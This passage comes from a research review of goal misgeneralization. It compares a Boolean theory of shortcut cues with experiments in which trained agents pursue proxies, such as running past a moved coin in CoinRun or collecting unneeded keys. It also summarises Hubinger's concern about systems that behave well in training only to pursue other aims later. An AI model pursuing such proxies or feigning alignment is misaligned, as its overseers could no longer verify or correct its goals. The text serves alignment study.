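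Word overlap and the second layer in Singh and colleagues' experiment act more like staircase steps, because the network uses their output in another solution. The n-gram sequence has the form of a staircase, but none of these studies tested whether removing an early step delays the later ones.

In the Boolean theory, a cue slows learning by reducing the error that remains. The language-model experiments of Chen and colleagues and of Singh and colleagues also point to a kind of interference that the theory leaves out, in which strategies appear to compete for the same attention heads. In Singh and colleagues' small model, the last term of the loss penalises having both strategies even when the error is zero. Such competition was less likely in the Boolean networks because they had enough neurons to give each feature its own group.

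None of this predicts the delay for natural text, because the accuracy of the nearest-noun rule there is unknown. Suppose one verb in ten had another noun between it and its subject, and the two nouns matched in number half the time. The nearest-noun rule would then be right for 95% of verbs, and by the Boolean formula, learning would be about five times slower. If only one verb in fifty had such a noun, the rule would be right for 99% of verbs, and learning would be about 25 times slower.

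Even with the true rate, the formula might not apply. Unlike a Boolean string, a sentence often contains a sign that the easy rule may fail, such as a preposition between the subject and the verb, and a model could learn to rely less on the nearest noun only in those sentences. Researchers could use the artificial tasks to measure the delay directly, by generating sentences in which the nearest noun matches the subject at rates from 50% to 100% and recording how long a transformer takes to learn the hierarchical rule at each rate.

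## Early proxies and the intended goal in trained agents

In the tasks so far, the training data supplied a correct answer for every example. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Agents can learn cues too. If the rewarded object is always in the same place during training, an agent gets as much reward by going to that place as by going to the object. Researchers call going to the place a proxy for the intended goal, which is going to the object.

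Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something that only coincided with the intended goal in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as behaviour that still looks goal-directed but earns little reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and add that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. Their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally.

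In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of ability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot and collected repeated penalties.

### The coin at the end of the level

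In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they ran to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin.

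An agent that runs to the right will sometimes reach the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. Shah and colleagues found that their agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible.

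Langosco and colleagues then trained agents on mixtures in which some levels had randomly placed coins. A 2% share of these levels made agents pursue the coin far more often, and larger shares helped further. With running right as the cue and the coin as the core feature, the 2% share lowered the agreement rate ρ from 1 to about 0.98. Ignoring the coin reduced reward by less than 2%, because running right still collects many of the moved coins. At the replication's accidental collection rate of 55.5%, an agent that ignored the coin would still earn about 99% of the available reward.

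Agents relied on a different proxy for longer in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues instead placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner during training, the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

In another game, agents collected keys and earned reward only for opening chests, which took one key each. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests. Collecting keys resembles a staircase step more than a separate cue, because an agent can't open a chest without a key. Learning to collect keys probably helped the agents learn to open chests, but they kept collecting keys they didn't need.

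### A language model that asks for the value of 6

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt with ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, and always asks for both values before answering. Gopher then correctly handled new expressions with one or three unknowns. But when told to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked what 6 was, although the prompt instructed it to give the value once all the variables were known.

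The examples given to Gopher fit two rules, "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask at least one question before answering", and its behaviour matched the second. The failure therefore doesn't require reinforcement learning. The result isn't evidence about learning order, though, because Gopher's weights did not change while it processed the examples.

### The argument from learning order

Langosco and colleagues give two reasons why a proxy may be easier to learn than the intended goal. It may depend on simpler features, or it may offer more frequent feedback, as keys do when chests are rarer or harder to open. From this starting point, one can argue that the order of learning decides which goal the agent ends up with. Each step has a counterpart in the Boolean tasks:

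| Step in the argument | Boolean counterpart |
|---|---|
| The agent learns an easy proxy first | The cue has the larger gradient signal |
| The proxy earns most of the reward | A network that knows only the cue has accuracy ρ |
| Little error remains to teach the intended goal | The core gradient shrinks to 4ρ(1 − ρ) of its usual size |
| The proxy stays | The cue keeps some weight in the output |

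Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a training level "distinguishing" if an agent can lose reward by pursuing the proxy there. Suppose an agent can earn a reward of at most 1 per level and a share α of the levels is distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most α on average. If α is 1% or less and training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, the resulting agent may pursue the proxy. Their theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

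The other steps depend on differences between reinforcement learning and the Boolean tasks.

### Reward is not a label

A network trained on labels receives the right answer even when it is confidently wrong, whereas an agent trained on reward learns only how well its own action worked. The simplest case is a task with one decision between two actions, where the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Suppose an agent has learned only the proxy and follows it with probability p. The table compares how strongly an example pushes on the output under the logistic loss with its average push under a policy gradient, the standard way of training on reward. These are illustrative calculations, not published measurements.

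| Probability of following the proxy | Push from a label, proxy right | Push from a label, proxy wrong | Push from reward, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

When a model is trained on labels, the examples that contradict the cue produce the largest gradients. An agent trained on reward gets no larger an expected gradient from these examples than from the others, because it almost never tries the other action and so almost never finds out that it is rewarded. If p is the probability that the agent chooses the rewarded action, the expected gradient is p(1 − p) both for examples that contradict the cue and for those that agree with it.

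With labels and ρ = 0.9, a network that has learned only the cue settles at a confidence of 0.9, where the core gradient is 36% of its starting size. With reward, an agent that has learned only the proxy earns 0.9 per decision by always following it, compared with 0.82 by following it 90% of the time. Its confidence therefore keeps rising, and the gradient towards the intended goal keeps shrinking, falling to 4% of its starting size at a confidence of 0.99.

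Designers usually add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping choices random. Langosco and colleagues gave this bonus a weight of 0.01. With that weight, the margin in the one-decision task at ρ = 0.9 would keep rising until it reached 80. Real games have many decisions per level and rescaled rewards, so these numbers don't carry over directly. But they suggest that a proxy could be harder to displace under reward than the Boolean theory predicts.

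### The agent changes its own data

In the Boolean tasks, minority examples appear at a fixed rate whatever the network does. But an agent's behaviour determines which situations it encounters, so it can make counterexamples rarer or more common.

Shah and colleagues demonstrated the second possibility with an agent that was rewarded for chopping down trees and learned continuously without resets. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing, so the best strategy was to leave enough standing. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement increased its reward, so its experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became competent, it cut down nearly every tree and received almost no reward for a long time. It then learned to leave the trees alone when few remained, and both the forest and the reward recovered.

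Here the agent learned the proxy first and later dropped it, because pursuing the proxy produced the situations in which it failed. In a version where no trees grew back once all were gone, the agent drove them extinct and could never recover. The agent's early behaviour therefore permanently changed the environment it was learning from, which does not happen in a task where a sampler supplies the data.

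### A goal is not one input feature

The Boolean cue is a known function of known bits, so a researcher can measure its weight in the output. It is less clear what to measure in an agent. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward to guide the actor's training. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them.

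To test whether the actor and critic had learned the same proxy, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. Apparently, the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

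The comparison is also weaker because a critic that has learned a proxy adds its errors to the actor's training signal, whereas a Boolean label stays correct whatever the network has learned.

### Does it matter what an agent learns first?

The last step of the argument, that the proxy stays, depends on how much early learning affects the final network. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes two possibilities in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. If path dependence is high, training runs can end in very different networks depending on what each run learned along the way. If it is low, similar training processes reach essentially the same simple solution, regardless of what happened early on.

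As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cites copies of BERT that researchers fine-tuned on identical data. The copies performed alike on the training task but sometimes very differently on other tests. He adds that repeated runs of the same reinforcement learning setup often range from success to complete failure. If training is highly path dependent, it matters how much each step of learning improves performance and how many steps a solution needs. In the Boolean tasks, the gradient signal and the leap roughly measure these two quantities.

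As evidence for low path dependence, Hubinger cites grokking on an arithmetic task, where the network eventually converges on exactly the right solution. He also cites work that compared the networks gradient descent finds with those you would get by drawing random weights until some fit the data. The two methods found particular solutions with similar probabilities. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence, but he considers both possibilities plausible and accepts that the truth may lie in between.

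On the low-path-dependence account, an early proxy does no lasting harm as long as the training data eventually rule it out. Hubinger says that moving the coin solves the CoinRun problem, and he assumes that sufficiently varied training will make a system understand what its designers want. He worries instead about systems that already behave perfectly in training but for different reasons, including a system that behaves well only so that it can pursue something else later. More varied data can't separate these systems, since they all score the same.

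Shah and colleagues give another example of a proxy removed by more varied training. Their agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, where monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer test episodes after it had destroyed all the monsters. An agent trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and behaved almost the same as one trained on the full 200 steps. They caution that designers can't foresee every kind of variation that will matter.

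The Boolean results support parts of both accounts, because the final outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights when the data set was fixed but not when fresh examples were unlimited.

### How many counterexamples an agent needs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how rare distinguishing levels can be before varied training fails. They built three maze games and trained agents on mixtures containing 0.001% to 10% distinguishing levels, with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested them on 256 distinguishing levels. The table also lists the agreement rate that each threshold implies.

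| Game | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels at which standard training succeeded | Agreement rate ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | go to the corner | about 10% | 0.9 |
| Cheese on a dish | go to the dish | about 1% | 0.99 |
| Keys and chests | collect keys | about 10% | 0.9 |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on levels that distinguished it from the intended goal. The thresholds differ tenfold between two games that both involve finding cheese in a maze, so the agreement rate alone doesn't determine the outcome. The first game may be harder because its proxy is a fixed place, which an agent can learn without recognising any object, but this is a guess.

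If the proxy only delayed learning, longer training should have lowered the thresholds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on the dish game for substantially longer, but the agents became only slightly more robust. This is weak evidence for a lasting effect, because an agent at ρ = 0.999 might need far more extra training than they gave it. By the Boolean formula, its early learning would be about 250 times slower.

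They also tested training methods that choose levels by regret, which is how far the agent's reward falls short of the best possible on that level. An agent that pursues the proxy has high regret on distinguishing levels, so these methods select those levels more often. The effect is the same as repeating the misclassified examples in Just Train Twice, but it continues throughout training. In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded at a share of 1%, where standard training failed. The most advanced method, which also made small edits to the selected levels and knew the best possible reward exactly, succeeded in all three games at every share above zero.

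When the highest achievable reward on a level is unknown, the method has to estimate regret from the best reward the agent has achieved so far. In the game with keys and chests, the agent rarely did well by chance on levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, so its estimated regret there was small and the editing method did worse than standard training. An agent that has never reached the intended goal provides little evidence of the reward it is missing, which is also why confident mistakes produce such small gradients when training on reward.

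### Training on one goal, then another

Varying the share of distinguishing levels doesn't test whether order matters, and few experiments do. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come closest. They trained 12 agents in mazes, each to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal for another 3 million steps, which gave 96 more agents. To measure preferences, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first.

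The agents kept valuing features of their first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agents valued the new goal's other feature much less than they would have without the overlap. Brown and Young compare this with gradient starvation.

They explain both effects with a small model. Each colour and shape has a value, and the values of an object's two features add up. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a ceiling. The table works through a simplified version in which the ceiling is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn.

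| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| red ring only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| red ring, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, red already has a value of 0.5 when the second stage begins. The agent can learn only another 0.5 before reaching the ceiling, and red gains half of that, so the ring ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. This agent would choose a red cross (1.25) over a red ring (1), although its most recent training rewarded only the ring.

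But the second stage never showed the agent a cross that it should have ignored. The experiment therefore shows that an early preference persists when nothing contradicts it, but it doesn't test whether the preference survives counterexamples. In the Boolean tasks, by contrast, the minority examples contradict the cue throughout.

Brown and Young also tested how much order matters across all their agents, including 190 that they trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. They measured how far each model's predicted choices were from the agents' actual ones:

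| Model | Prediction error, all agents | Prediction error on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Ignores everything except the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Random guessing | 0.368 | 0.378 |

An agent's earlier training clearly matters, since a model that leaves it out does much worse. Brown and Young conclude that the order of the training stages also has a real effect, but that it accounts for only a small part of the variation in preferences. They used one network design and one random seed per agent, so some of the remaining differences between agents may be due to chance.

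Their results also show how hard it is to predict which proxy will be easy. Shape influenced their agents' preferences more than colour did, but when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

Whether a network keeps an early behaviour when later training contradicts it may depend on whether it continues to train on the early data. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) trained small networks first on human behaviour that respected a constraint and then in a sandbox that rewarded only task completion. Networks that kept replaying the earlier examples kept the behaviour. Without replay, the probability of violating the constraint passed 0.99 within five sandbox exposures per situation at all four learning rates. At the highest rate, it rose from below 0.007 to at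 least 0.999.

In the reverse order, with 2,000 rounds of sandbox training followed by 20,000 rounds of human examples, networks with full replay still violated the constraint about 10% of the time. Sandbox training made up 9% of all rounds, so these networks may have reflected the mixture of their data regardless of its order.

A more direct test would train several groups of CoinRun agents on the same number of levels with moved coins and vary only when those levels appear. One group would see them from the start and another only after it had learned to run right. Both would then finish on the same mixture of levels, so the most recent data could not explain a difference between them. Researchers would record how often the agents reach moved coins throughout training and compare the results with those of a control group whose coins are always placed randomly. If the early proxy only delays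 learning, the groups should converge as the final phase gets longer. If what an agent learns first decides the outcome, the late group should keep running past the coin.
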